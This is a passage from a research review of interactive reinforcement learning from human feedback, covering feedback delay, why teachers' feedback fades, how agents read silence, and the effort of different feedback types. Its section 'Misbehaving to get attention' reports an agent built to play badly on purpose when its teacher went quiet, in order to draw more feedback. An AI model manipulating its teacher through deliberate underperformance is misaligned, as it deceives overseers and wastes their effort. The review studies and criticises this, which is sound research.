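| Warnell and colleagues (2017) | Bowling | anywhere from 0.2 to 4 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Bowling | exactly 2 seconds |
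| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Finding treasure, hide-and-seek | exactly 1 second |
| Poole and Lee (2026) | Steering to a goal along a set path | a window of 0.6 seconds |

Some of this variety is reasonable because tasks differ. The two Bowling studies even agree on an average of 2.1 seconds, the middle of the range from 0.2 to 4 seconds. But few of these numbers come from measuring the teachers. Zhang and colleagues, who built GUIDE, chose theirs after trying the tasks themselves and used them for all 50 participants.

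In the most recent study in the table, *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026), a person judged recordings of people steering a simulated agent, and a program learned from both the recordings and the judgements. The study still used a TAMER-style window, because people respond late to a moving replay just as they do to a live agent. With recordings, a designer could avoid this problem by letting the teacher pause and mark the exact frame.

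### Signals that refer to more than one action

TAMER's integral assumes that each feedback signal refers to a single action. Knox and Stone accepted that this would sometimes be wrong but expected little harm, because the method spreads credit over several steps. That is reasonable when the teacher is judging a quick movement, but a good move in Mountain Car can be a long swing up one hill to gain speed for the other. A teacher who approves of the whole swing may press the key only once, at the end, and with a Uniform(0.2, 0.6) delay distribution, only 0.4 seconds of the swing is then rewarded.

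A wider window would cover the variation in delay, but it would also make feedback about single actions less precise. COACH has two traces and lets the teacher, who knows what the feedback refers to, choose between them. The teacher then has to make another decision with every signal, and the only person who tried this had helped to design the system.

With continuous feedback, such as GUIDE's mouse pointer, the agent can match each value with the moment one or two seconds earlier, so it does not have to share out credit among several actions. This makes it more important to get the delay right. Ji and Chen turned the same recordings into comparisons by taking ten values in a row, which cover five seconds, and pairing each with every other to get 45 comparisons. They chose a short window because a teacher's standards are steadier over a few seconds than over a whole session. The comparisons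 do not correct the timing. The values are half a second apart, so if the assumed delay is wrong by half a second, every value in the window belongs to the neighbouring clip.

### Delays that vary

A window that is too narrow can exclude the right action. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) reports a delay of about 660 milliseconds between a robot's movement and the person's response. In the Mountain Car example, an action 660 milliseconds before the key press falls in step 5. Uniform(0.2, 0.6) gives that step no credit and instead credits the three steps before the most recent one.

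Delay also varies between people and from moment to moment. Arakawa and colleagues argue that it depends on how well the person is concentrating and how complicated the situation is. Their agent learned even when the true delays followed a different distribution from the one it assumed, but the teacher in that test was a program. The human teachers in GUIDE took a reflex test before they taught. In hide-and-seek, the fastest-moving of the three tasks, those with quicker reflexes tended to train better agents. Zhang and colleagues think this is because quick responses matched the right actions more closely. If so, the fixed one-second delay suited some teachers better than others. People with quick reflexes may also follow a fast game better.

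The delay also depends on the type of signal. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed the faces of 17 people who watched a simulated taxi but had not been asked to teach it. The taxi earned money for collecting passengers and lost money for crashing, and its earnings determined the viewers' pay. Nods after good events and frowns after bad ones were most common about 1.5 seconds after the event, which is later than every key-press window in the table except those for Bowling. A designer who switches from key presses to facial expressions therefore needs to change the delay as well.

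A short test before each session could measure the teacher's delay, for instance by timing their responses to events that occur at known times. This would give the agent a better initial estimate than a figure from an earlier experiment with different people. But a simple reflex test would probably underestimate the delay, because giving feedback also requires judgement.

### Feedback about what comes next

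Every method so far matches feedback to past actions, but people also use rewards to encourage what they want to happen next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen, pick things up, put them down and use them on each other. Teachers used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about it.

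The instructions described the rewards as feedback messages and told teachers that they could not tell Sophie what to do. If teachers had followed this strictly, their object rewards would all have referred to the object Sophie had just used, but for eight teachers, fewer than half did. A clearer test was whether teachers rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Fifteen of the 18 did so at least once. Sophie had done nothing with the empty object that deserved praise, so Thomaz and colleagues took such a reward to mean "use this next".

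In interviews, many teachers confirmed that they had used object rewards to point out what Sophie should use next. Others said they had not understood what object rewards were for, so some of the odd clicks may have come from confusion. Being able to click on an object may have encouraged people to point at things, and teachers with only two keys might do this less often. Many teachers gave up on object rewards during the session, after noticing that they worked no differently from ordinary ones.

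The recordings of faces suggest that people react ahead of events even when they are not trying to guide anyone. Cui and colleagues found that reactions clustered between 2.8 seconds before and 3.6 seconds after an event. A viewer who sees the taxi heading for a parked car may well wince before it hits. But some of the early reactions may have been late responses to a previous event, and the best model they found used only people's facial expressions after each event.

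TAMER and COACH would both assign a reward meant for the next action to the wrong action. Suppose the car is pushing left and the teacher presses the approval key to encourage a switch to the right. TAMER credits the steps between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, which were all pushes to the left, so the car becomes less likely to switch. A teacher who sees a good move coming can also press the key the moment it happens, and the agent then gives that move no credit because it came less than 0.2 seconds before the key press.

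In principle, the density f could extend to negative delays, so that a signal also gives credit to the steps that follow it. The agent would have to wait for those steps to happen before using the signal. This would also make signals more ambiguous, because a press as the car changes direction could be praise for the old direction or encouragement for the new one, and the agent could not tell which from the timing alone.

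Thomaz and colleagues planned to let the teacher distinguish feedback from guidance about the next action. In the next version of their game, the left mouse button would send feedback and the right button would send guidance. If a teacher right-clicked on the bowl before Sophie chose her next action, Sophie would try to pick one that involved the bowl.

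## Why do teachers give less feedback over time, and can the agent change that?

An agent can learn from a person only while that person keeps giving feedback, and people tend to give less as time goes on. This problem was already visible in Cobot, the chat agent from 2000. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes how Cobot learned in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people moved through the rooms of an imaginary mansion and talked to each other. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay quiet, bring up sport or politics, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two people, or start a "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game in which everyone who shares a feeling says so. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it, and a hug or a spank counted as a milder reward or punishment. Cobot applied each signal to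 its latest action, which was usually the one the person meant because its actions came minutes apart.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, about one for every twenty actions. Of these people, 218 gave 20 signals or fewer, and only 15 gave 50 or more. One person, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave 594, almost a fifth of the total.

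Cobot learned a separate policy for each person and combined the policies of those in the room. For most people the policy stayed close to random choice, because they gave too little feedback to reveal any preference. But user M liked roll calls, and M's policy chose them 99 per cent of the time. User S gave 69 feedback signals and preferred comments on the mood of the room. S's policy chose these 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent under random choice. When either was present, Cobot's behaviour shifted clearly towards what that person liked.

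Researchers usually take a rising average reward as a sign that an agent is learning, but Cobot's average fell, both overall and for Users M and S individually. The total amount of feedback, including both rewards and punishments, also fell, so the drop was not caused by more punishments. Suppose a person rewards 10 of Cobot's first 100 actions, finds that it now behaves as they like, and rewards only 2 of the next 100. The average reward per action drops from 0.10 over the first 100 actions to 0.06 over all 200, although the behaviour has improved. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success and instead compared each person's pattern of rewards with the policy Cobot had learned from it.

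### Why feedback fades

Isbell and colleagues gave two reasons for the decline. One is that tastes change. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them at first could later irritate them. The other is that satisfied people see no need to keep rewarding good behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake.

Novelty mattered to some extent. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that people's interactions with Cobot rose from about 3 to more than 50 per 1,000 events when it began to answer questions about who talked to whom. The rate later levelled off but stayed higher than before. One of Cobot's teachers, User O, seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when Cobot kept repeating them.

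Discouragement may also have played a part. Isbell and colleagues expected people to lose interest quickly if their training had no visible effect, and for most of the 254 people, training changed very little. This could explain why so many stopped after a few signals, though it does not fit Users M and S, who got what they wanted.

MacGlashan and colleagues name fatigue and policy-dependent feedback as two more possible reasons. Policy-dependent feedback is their term for people's tendency to judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also cites evidence that people use feedback more to communicate than to reinforce, and someone who uses praise to tell the agent something has little reason to repeat it once the agent has understood.

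COACH models human feedback as the advantage function, under which praise would fade as the agent improves. Suppose a good action leads to a total future reward of 10 and the only alternative leads to 0. An agent that takes the good action half the time can expect 5, so the good action has an advantage of 10 − 5 = 5 and the bad one 0 − 5 = −5. Once the agent takes the good action 90 per cent of the time, it can expect 9, and the advantages become 1 and −9. Praise for the good action should therefore shrink, while criticism of a lapse should grow. A teacher who was merely satisfied would instead let the occasional lapse pass.

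Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | When feedback should fall | What should bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | As teaching time adds up, however the agent behaves | A rest |
| Boredom | As the same behaviour repeats | Something new, even if it is no better |
| Satisfaction | Once the agent does well enough | A serious or lasting decline |
| Policy-dependent feedback | As each action becomes usual | Any change from the usual, good or bad |
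| Discouragement | When teaching has no visible effect | Visible progress |

Cobot's records can't be used to separate these explanations, because the passage of time, the repetition and the improvement in behaviour all happened together. Isbell and colleagues also do not report how often Users M and S visited over the months, so part of the decline could be due to fewer visits. A better test would control what the agent does, for example by making it relapse at a chosen moment or preventing it from improving.

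Researchers can also ask people how they feel, but the questions need to be specific. *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports an average score of 1.69 out of 5 on a scale of fatigue and habituation after repeated trials with a robot. The participants were using the robot rather than teaching it. The score also combines tiredness, frustration and boredom, so even a high score would not have shown which was the problem.

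### The same step, praised or punished

MacGlashan and colleagues controlled the agent's behaviour in an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They learned beforehand that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

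After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and +50. Its labels included praise and treats on one side and scolding and a mild electric shock on the other, with "Do Nothing" at zero. The scripted dog behaved as described for two runs. On the third, every dog took the alright route, and MacGlashan and colleagues compared the ratings of that route's first step.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
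|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and to punish it otherwise. Ratings from the group that had seen bad behaviour differed significantly from those of each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue cannot easily explain the difference, because people in all three groups had already watched two runs.

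The results fit the advantage function less well than this suggests. A dog that had always taken the detour did nothing unusual on the third run, so the advantage of its first step was about zero, yet people rated that step −18.3. The good dog had become worse, so its rating should have been the lowest, but it was slightly higher than the alright dog's. Perhaps people give credit for improvement and otherwise compare the dog with the route they want. The experiment also provides little evidence about how often people give feedback, because it required a rating at every step. It makes policy-dependent feedback a credible cause of fading praise, but doesn't show that this was the cause in Cobot's case.

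Another experiment tested whether people give less feedback because they feel they have finished teaching. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had students give feedback to a TAMER agent playing Tetris. Twenty-seven knew they were teaching it, while 30 believed they were only critiquing a recording of a learning agent. The researchers mostly predicted that the teachers' feedback would drop sharply once the agent was playing reasonably well. But over 720 piece placements, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents learned. A Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures.

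This counts against the idea that people stop mainly because they consider the lesson finished, since the critics weren't teaching one. People may still have given less feedback because they were satisfied in some other way. Both groups watched an agent whose play could improve, and even a critic may stop praising moves that have become routine. A session of 720 placements is also very short compared with Cobot's five months.

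### What silence tells the agent

A teacher can fall silent for many reasons, so the agent needs a way to interpret silence. The simplest is to ignore it, as TAMER does. Another is to count it as a reward of zero, but this can undo earlier teaching. For example, if an action earns one +1 followed by nine silences, an agent that averages these signals lowers its estimate for the action from 1 to 0.1. A satisfied teacher would then have to keep praising the action to stop the estimate from falling.

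Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, interpret a teacher's silence as evidence based on that teacher's habits. Dog trainers often reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish, so when no treat comes, the dog has probably done something wrong. If a teacher only punishes, silence suggests that the learner did something right.

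In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) classified 227 training sessions and found that teachers were more likely to stay silent after wrong actions than after right ones. In 125 sessions, the teacher usually responded to right actions but not to wrong ones. In 93, the teacher usually responded to both. In 6, the teacher usually responded to wrong actions but not to right ones, and in 3 the teacher was mostly silent.

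Their model uses three probabilities. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after judging an action right with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after judging it wrong with probability μ⁻. The chances of silence are therefore

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

If p is the agent's current belief that the action was right, Bayes' rule gives its belief after a silence:

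p × P(silence | right) / [p × P(silence | right) + (1 − p) × P(silence | wrong)].

The table starts from p = 0.5 and uses values from Loftin and colleagues' simulations, with ε at 0.05 and each μ at either 0.1 or 0.9.

| Teacher's habit | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Belief that the action was right, after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly rewards | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
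| Responds to both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mainly punishes | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Explicit praise would raise the belief to 0.95 whatever the teacher's habit. Only the reading of silence depends on knowing the teacher.

Loftin and colleagues' first algorithm, SABL, assumes a fixed habit. The second, I-SABL, infers the habit from situations where explicit feedback has already shown what the teacher wants. Suppose the agent starts by assigning equal probability to a teacher who mainly rewards and one who mainly punishes. It then makes a move that earlier feedback has shown to be wrong, and the teacher stays silent. The probability of that silence is 0.86 if the teacher mainly rewards and 0.14 if they mainly punish, so the agent raises its probability that the teacher mainly rewards from 0.5 to 0.86.

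The agent next tries an unfamiliar action and again gets no feedback. Averaged over the two possible habits, the chance of silence is 0.86 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24 if the action was right, and 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.76 if it was wrong. So the agent now gives the action a 24 per cent chance of being right. The real algorithm does this for the whole training history at once and considers every value of μ⁺ and μ⁻ between 0 and 1.

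Volunteers tested the algorithms by teaching an animated dog to chase rats that approached a cornfield from twelve directions. In the first study, SABL reached a completely correct policy in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 per cent for an agent that ignored silence and 19 per cent for one that counted it as zero. In the second, I-SABL succeeded in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. SABL's drop between the studies suggests that results depend heavily on who is teaching, since the first study recruited university students and amateur dog trainers, while the second recruited only dog trainers, 26 of whom completed at least one session.

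SABL learned more slowly or failed when it misinterpreted a simulated teacher's silence. With a teacher who mainly rewarded, it needed about 65 steps to identify the intended behaviour when it correctly assumed this habit, and 153 when it assumed a teacher who responded to everything. When it assumed a teacher who mainly punished, it failed in most runs because it treated every silence after a mistake as approval. I-SABL, which had to infer the teacher's habit, needed 69 steps.

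The teacher's effort also depended on whether they mainly rewarded or mainly punished. I-SABL needed about 15 explicit signals from a simulated teacher who mainly punished, compared with 54 from one who mainly rewarded. As the agent improves, most of its actions are right, and a punishing teacher can confirm them by doing nothing. This style would suit an impatient teacher, but few people naturally teach that way. Knox and colleagues likewise found that people gave more reward than punishment in every group they studied.

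I-SABL treats a teacher's strategy as constant, although Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that teachers may change strategy as the agent's behaviour changes. This is a problem when feedback fades during a session. If a teacher rewards every right action at first and then, once satisfied, stops responding, an agent that has learned to read this teacher's silence as disapproval will repeatedly count it as evidence against good behaviour. With the numbers above, one item of praise raises the odds that an action is right by a factor of 19 and each silence lowers them by a factor of about 6, so two silences outweigh the praise.

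### Can silence simply count as approval?

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested a simpler rule. Twenty-six volunteers judged five-minute videos of Pac-Man, which paused after each move to give them time to respond. They still gave no feedback 30 per cent of the time.

The agent converted the judgements of each move into a probability that the move was good:

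P(good) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ),

where d is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, and C is the assumed accuracy of a judgement, set at 0.7. One approval gives a probability of 0.7 and two give 0.84. The agent then favoured moves with high probabilities while it learned to play by trial and error. Counting each silence as an approval led to better learning than ignoring it or counting it as a disapproval.

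This does not establish that silent teachers generally approve. The moves in the videos were better than random ones, so even a program that labelled every move good did better than one that labelled every move bad. An agent that mostly makes mistakes might learn the wrong behavior if it treated silence as approval. Cederborg and colleagues point this out and call for tests on other tasks.

They also tried telling teachers in advance what silence would mean. The teachers first judged two videos without such a rule. Half were then told that silence would mean the move was acceptable, and the other half that it would mean Pac-Man could have done better. Everyone then judged mirror images of the same videos. The table gives the agents' average score during learning, with silence not yet counted as a judgement.

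| Instructions about silence | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 462 | 413 |
| Silence means acceptable | 447 | 371 |
| Silence means could be better | 459 | 410 |
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |

Telling people that silence meant approval made their explicit judgements less useful. The instruction asked them to object whenever Pac-Man could have done better, which probably led them to judge adequate moves harshly. Tiredness is unlikely to explain why their judgements became less useful, because the group given the opposite instruction also taught last and did almost as well as before. Agents also did better when they counted silence as approval, even when teachers had agreed that it meant the opposite. Agreeing on a rule therefore doesn't guarantee that people will follow it or that the agent should follow it.

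The teacher's other behaviour may help the agent interpret a silence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) observes that if a person can either correct a robot or switch it off, switching it off also shows that they did not think a correction was better. Facial reactions like those Cui and colleagues filmed might help too. Neither kind of evidence is enough to determine what the agent should conclude when the teacher has simply left.

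### Misbehaving to get attention

An agent could try to prevent silence instead of interpreting it. In their second experiment, Knox and colleagues tested whether an agent could get more feedback by playing badly when its teacher's feedback declined. They expected that it would, and that it would learn better as a result.

The agent tracked how often its Tetris teacher had recently responded, using two running totals:

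a ← 0.2a + 1 if the teacher responded, or 0.2a if not
b ← 0.2b + 1
frequency = a / b.

A factor of 0.2 makes the memory very short. After a long run of constant feedback, both totals are 1.25 and the frequency is 1. One silence reduces a to 0.25 while b stays at 1.25, so the frequency drops to 0.2. A second silence reduces it to 0.04. The agent picked each move from a list of five, ranging from the one it rated best to the one it rated worst, and a lower frequency generally made the bad moves more likely. The agent therefore began to play badly soon after the teacher stopped giving feedback.

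Nineteen teachers trained an ordinary agent that always played its best move, and 30 trained the agent that reacted to silence. Another 30 trained an agent that played badly according to someone else's pattern of feedback, so Knox and colleagues could separate the effect of bad play in general from that of bad play in response to the teacher.

In the full sample, the groups did not differ significantly in how often teachers gave feedback. The ordinary agents learned significantly better than both kinds of misbehaving agent (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024). Bad moves during training did not directly lower the scores, because every agent played its best moves in the tests.

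Knox and colleagues then looked only at teachers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines a game, reasoning that misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly anyway. In this subset, the reactive agents received more feedback than the ordinary ones, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). In their introduction, they nevertheless state that tying bad moves to the teacher's silence increases feedback. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) later repeated the claim in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, writing that the reactive agents drew more feedback overall.

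The subset only weakly supports that claim. It includes 16 of the 19 teachers with ordinary agents but only 10 of the 30 with reactive ones, partly because removing one teacher also removed the person matched with them. If misbehaviour makes an agent harder to train, the teachers who still succeeded may have been unusually diligent, and diligent people may give more feedback to any agent.

Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poorer learning. Feedback on deliberately bad moves may have taught the agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needed to tell the best move from the second best. Frustration may also have made the teachers' judgements worse. To separate the two explanations, they propose replacing all the human labels with labels from a fixed formula. If the misbehaving agents still learned less, the cause would be their choice of moves.

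### Showing the teacher a score

An agent can also hold the teacher's attention openly, by showing how it is doing. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) analysed data from 51 people who taught a Tetris agent over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. Sixteen saw only the game. The others also saw a bar chart, which showed 16 of them the lines cleared in each game and the other 19 the agent's uncertainty about each move.

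The uncertainty score measured how far the current situation was from the three most similar situations in which the teacher had already given feedback. The quality of that feedback did not affect the score, so a teacher could shorten the bars by pressing either key.

| Display | Pieces placed during training | Feedback given | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Comparison group | Comparison group | 926.5 |
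| Performance | 5.7 times more | 1.7 times more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 2.7 times more | 3.9 times more | 645.1 |

Both displays significantly increased the amount of feedback, but in different ways. Teachers who saw the agent's performance trained for much longer but gave less than half as much feedback per piece as the comparison group. Those who saw its uncertainty pressed the keys more often per piece. The performance display was better for keeping people from leaving, while the uncertainty display was better for collecting key presses.

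Neither difference in final performance was statistically significant (p = 0.27 for the performance display and p = 0.24 for the uncertainty display). According to the abstract, performance information improved the agents, but the data support that claim only tentatively. The performance group was ahead throughout training and the uncertainty group behind, but the same few agents produce every point on each group's curve, so a handful of good or bad teachers could account for the whole pattern.

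Li and colleagues think that the uncertainty display distracted people from the game. To test this, they took feedback from teachers who had seen no display and added random approval or disapproval to some of the moves those teachers had left unjudged. When they added it to a quarter of these moves, the resulting agents closely matched those of the uncertainty group in final performance and average uncertainty. After the first 400 placements, however, adding it to half of the moves matched the uncertainty scores better. The simulation shows that careless key presses could explain the poor results, but not that people really pressed at random, especially since the researchers chose the share that fitted best.

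Another reason the extra feedback helped so little is that many of the signals came after the first 600 or so placements, by which point the agents had made nearly all their progress.

Some people may have responded to the uncertainty bars out of sympathy. Among teachers who saw the bars, those with higher scores on an empathy questionnaire trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). However, Li and colleagues tested 24 such correlations, and this one would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

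### Should an agent try to get more feedback?

Simulation results are consistent with these experiments. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) varied how often a simulated teacher gave advice and how consistently good the advice was. It found that more frequent advice added little, while consistency made a large difference. When the advice was poor, more of it slightly reduced the agent's reward. An agent needs some feedback to learn from its teacher, but beyond some point, more feedback helps only if it gives the agent new and correct information.

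This weakens the practical case for manipulating teachers. Knox and colleagues themselves argue that an agent that can manipulate a person should not necessarily do so, and that designers should weigh the benefit against the human effort it takes. They also call it ethically questionable to deceive teachers for better results. In their first experiment, letting people think they were merely critics brought no gain. Loftin and colleagues similarly distinguish their own approach, which uses the feedback people naturally give and does not try to change it.

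Deliberate mistakes carry a further risk if feedback is policy-dependent. A teacher who sees an agent play badly will form a low opinion of its usual play, and may then praise mediocre moves. The agent has already learned better moves, but it will treat this praise as evidence that the mediocre ones are good. A performance chart does not mislead the teacher this way, but it can keep them training the agent long after it has stopped improving. Li and colleagues' performance group spent more than twice as long on training as the comparison group, but the extra time brought no statistically reliable improvement.

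## Which kinds of feedback cost people the most effort?

Teachers with limited patience can give more feedback if each signal takes less effort. Experiments with real teachers only partly support designers' frequent assumption that feedback is easiest when it needs the fewest inputs, which would make choosing between two clips easier than giving a demonstration. The ranking of feedback types by effort also changes with how researchers measure it.

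### Questionnaires, response times and second tasks

Researchers usually measure effort with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and success. They do this after a session, so the ratings reflect an overall impression and don't show which moments were unusually hard. People also use rating scales differently, so comparisons between kinds of feedback are more reliable when the same person rates every kind.

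Response time is easier to collect, but it includes everything that happens between the question and the answer. Someone who watches two five-second clips one after the other spends ten seconds before choosing, and someone who looks away for a moment appears to be thinking hard.

Researchers can also give the teacher a second task, such as pressing a key when a light changes colour. If teaching takes up most of a person's attention, they should be slower to notice the change. But they will also respond late if their hands are busy, and they can do well on one task by neglecting the other.

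Many studies use none of these measures. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies of robots that learn from people. Eight counted the signals people gave, but only five measured cognitive load. The review included only studies that looked at effects on people as well as on robots, so these measures are probably less common in the wider literature.

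### Marking the good part of a clip

The broadest comparison is *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), in which 144 people were asked to give feedback in four ways. Half worked with a simulated lunar lander, which has to land upright between two flags, and half with captions for photographs. The paper's names for the four types are easy to misread, because "categorizing" refers to ordinary evaluative feedback, while "evaluating" means picking out part of a clip or picture.

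| Name in the study | With the lander | With the captions |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly it with four keys | Type a caption |
| Categorizing | Approve or disapprove of one flight | Approve or disapprove of one caption |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two flights | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a flight | Mark the parts of the picture that justify the caption |

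Everyone answered five questions of each type for their task, while also pressing a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink.

Both groups rated evaluating as the most mentally demanding type of feedback, and it also took them longest and frustrated them most. This is a problem for designers, because a teacher who marks the best part of a flight solves much of the credit assignment problem for the agent. With the lander, people also found sorting harder than categorizing, and sorting took them longer than either categorizing or showing. Showing was among the easiest types, although it gives a person by far the most possible responses.

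The second task produced a different ranking. With the lander, people noticed the pink circle significantly later when showing than when categorizing. With the captions, they noticed it fastest when evaluating, which they had rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slow tasks may have given people more opportunities to respond to the circle. In the lander task, flying also kept people's fingers on the keys, so a late response need not mean that they were thinking harder. The ratings, response times and frustration scores all indicate that evaluating was hardest, so the second task is less convincing evidence here.

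The good result for demonstrations may not carry over to harder tasks. The researchers deliberately chose a simple version of each type of feedback, and four keys are much easier to master than a helicopter's controls. They also measured how confident people felt about their answers but not how good the demonstrations were, and flying a lander may be easy if it doesn't have to be done well.

Effort did not determine which kinds of feedback people preferred, either. In the lander task, they preferred sorting to categorizing, although they had rated sorting as harder. In the caption task, they ranked categorizing first and showing third. They ranked evaluating last in both tasks.

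### Telling the agent what to do

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, found that people gave more action advice than approval, even though advice should be harder to give because the teacher has to know the right action. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning taught a Mountain Car agent. Ten agreed or disagreed with the car's last action, and ten told it whether to accelerate left or right next. They had half a second to respond at each step, which they could lengthen or shorten by a quarter, and they stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

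Advisers gave input on more than twice as many steps as judges (p = 0.037), and on almost twice the share of the steps available to them (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count both differences as significant, but their threshold was 0.1146, the same as the p-value of another result they accept. Only the difference in the number of steps is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. They also conclude that advisers were willing to help for longer, but they report the number of steps rather than the time spent teaching. Across both groups, people gave input on an average of only 9.15 steps.

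The clearest difference was in accuracy, with advice correct almost twice as often as judgement. Delay could explain most of this. Suppose a judge is always right but one step late, and the untrained car chooses at random between its three actions (accelerate left, accelerate right or coast). An approval then falls on the right action one time in three, and a disapproval falls on a wrong action two times in three. About 66 per cent of the judgements in the study were approvals, so this judge would be correct only about 45 per cent of the time. An adviser who is one step late is still nearly always right, because the best direction changes only when the car turns round. Bignold and colleagues give the same explanation, and found that the advisers' mistakes clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes.

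Two features of the experiment favoured advice. Everyone heard the solution to the task beforehand, which removed the hardest part of advising. The car also followed advice immediately, whereas a judgement only raised or lowered its reward by 1. The advisers may have kept going because they could see the car respond. The study gives good reason to use advice when the teacher knows the task and the agent moves quickly, but it doesn't show that advice takes less thought.

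### Rating one clip or comparing two

The usual argument for comparisons is that people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 20 people who each taught one of three simulated robots. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better clip in each pair. The two sessions came in random order, with a break between them.

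On average, participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute (one every 4.3 seconds) but only 8.7 comparisons (one every 6.9 seconds). The clips lasted one to two seconds, so watching the second clip may account for much of the gap. Deciding also took time. With Cheetah, a running robot whose clips often looked alike, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. Sorting also took longer than categorizing in Koppol and colleagues' lander results.

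People told White and colleagues that comparisons were more demanding than ratings and made them feel more insecure and discouraged. But they split evenly on which method they preferred, and one person liked comparisons because they were more of a challenge. The agents that learned from ratings did about as well as those that learned from comparisons, or better. However, the researchers could score only two of the robots, and each had only seven teachers, so a few poor teachers had a large effect on the averages.

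A good-or-bad rating and a choice between two clips each carry at most one bit, so ratings can supply more information per minute. But shifts in a teacher's standards during a session harm ratings more than comparisons, and White and colleagues accept that tired or distracted people may not rate consistently. Ratings also become less useful as the agent improves, because they don't show which of two "good" clips is better. A finer scale would help up to a point. When one of the researchers trained Cheetah with two to eight rating categories, three to seven worked better than two or eight.

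### Answering questions or moving the robot's arm

Demonstrating a task to a physical robot can mean taking hold of its arm and guiding it through the task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied an alternative for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The arm should keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and avoid both a laptop and a person. Few people can attend to all four goals at once, so demonstrations usually convey some goals better than others. The robot works out which goals the demonstrations neglected, then shows the teacher pairs of movements that differ on those goals and asks which movement in each pair is better. It can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the teacher to focus on that.

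Twelve people each answered 80 comparisons, with and without the targeted questions and with and without the explanations. The explanations significantly reduced their NASA-TLX workload (p = 0.002) and made the questions easier to answer. Targeting the questions had no detectable effect on workload (p = 0.985), although it greatly improved what the robot learned. An agent choosing what to ask therefore cannot assume that a more informative question is easier to answer.

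The explanations also improved learning, but they saved effort by letting people ignore three of the four goals. The answers then contain no information about how to balance a neglected goal against the others. In simulations with a single neglected goal, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the robot's performance declined as it collected more answers. Some participants noticed the problem. One was unsure how much weight to give the highlighted goal, and another preferred to balance the goals personally. In the final ranking, participants did not significantly favour the versions with explanations.

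Merker and colleagues then compared these workload scores with those of 12 other people, who had guided a robot's arm by hand in an earlier study that also used explanations.

| NASA-TLX score | Comparisons | Guiding the arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

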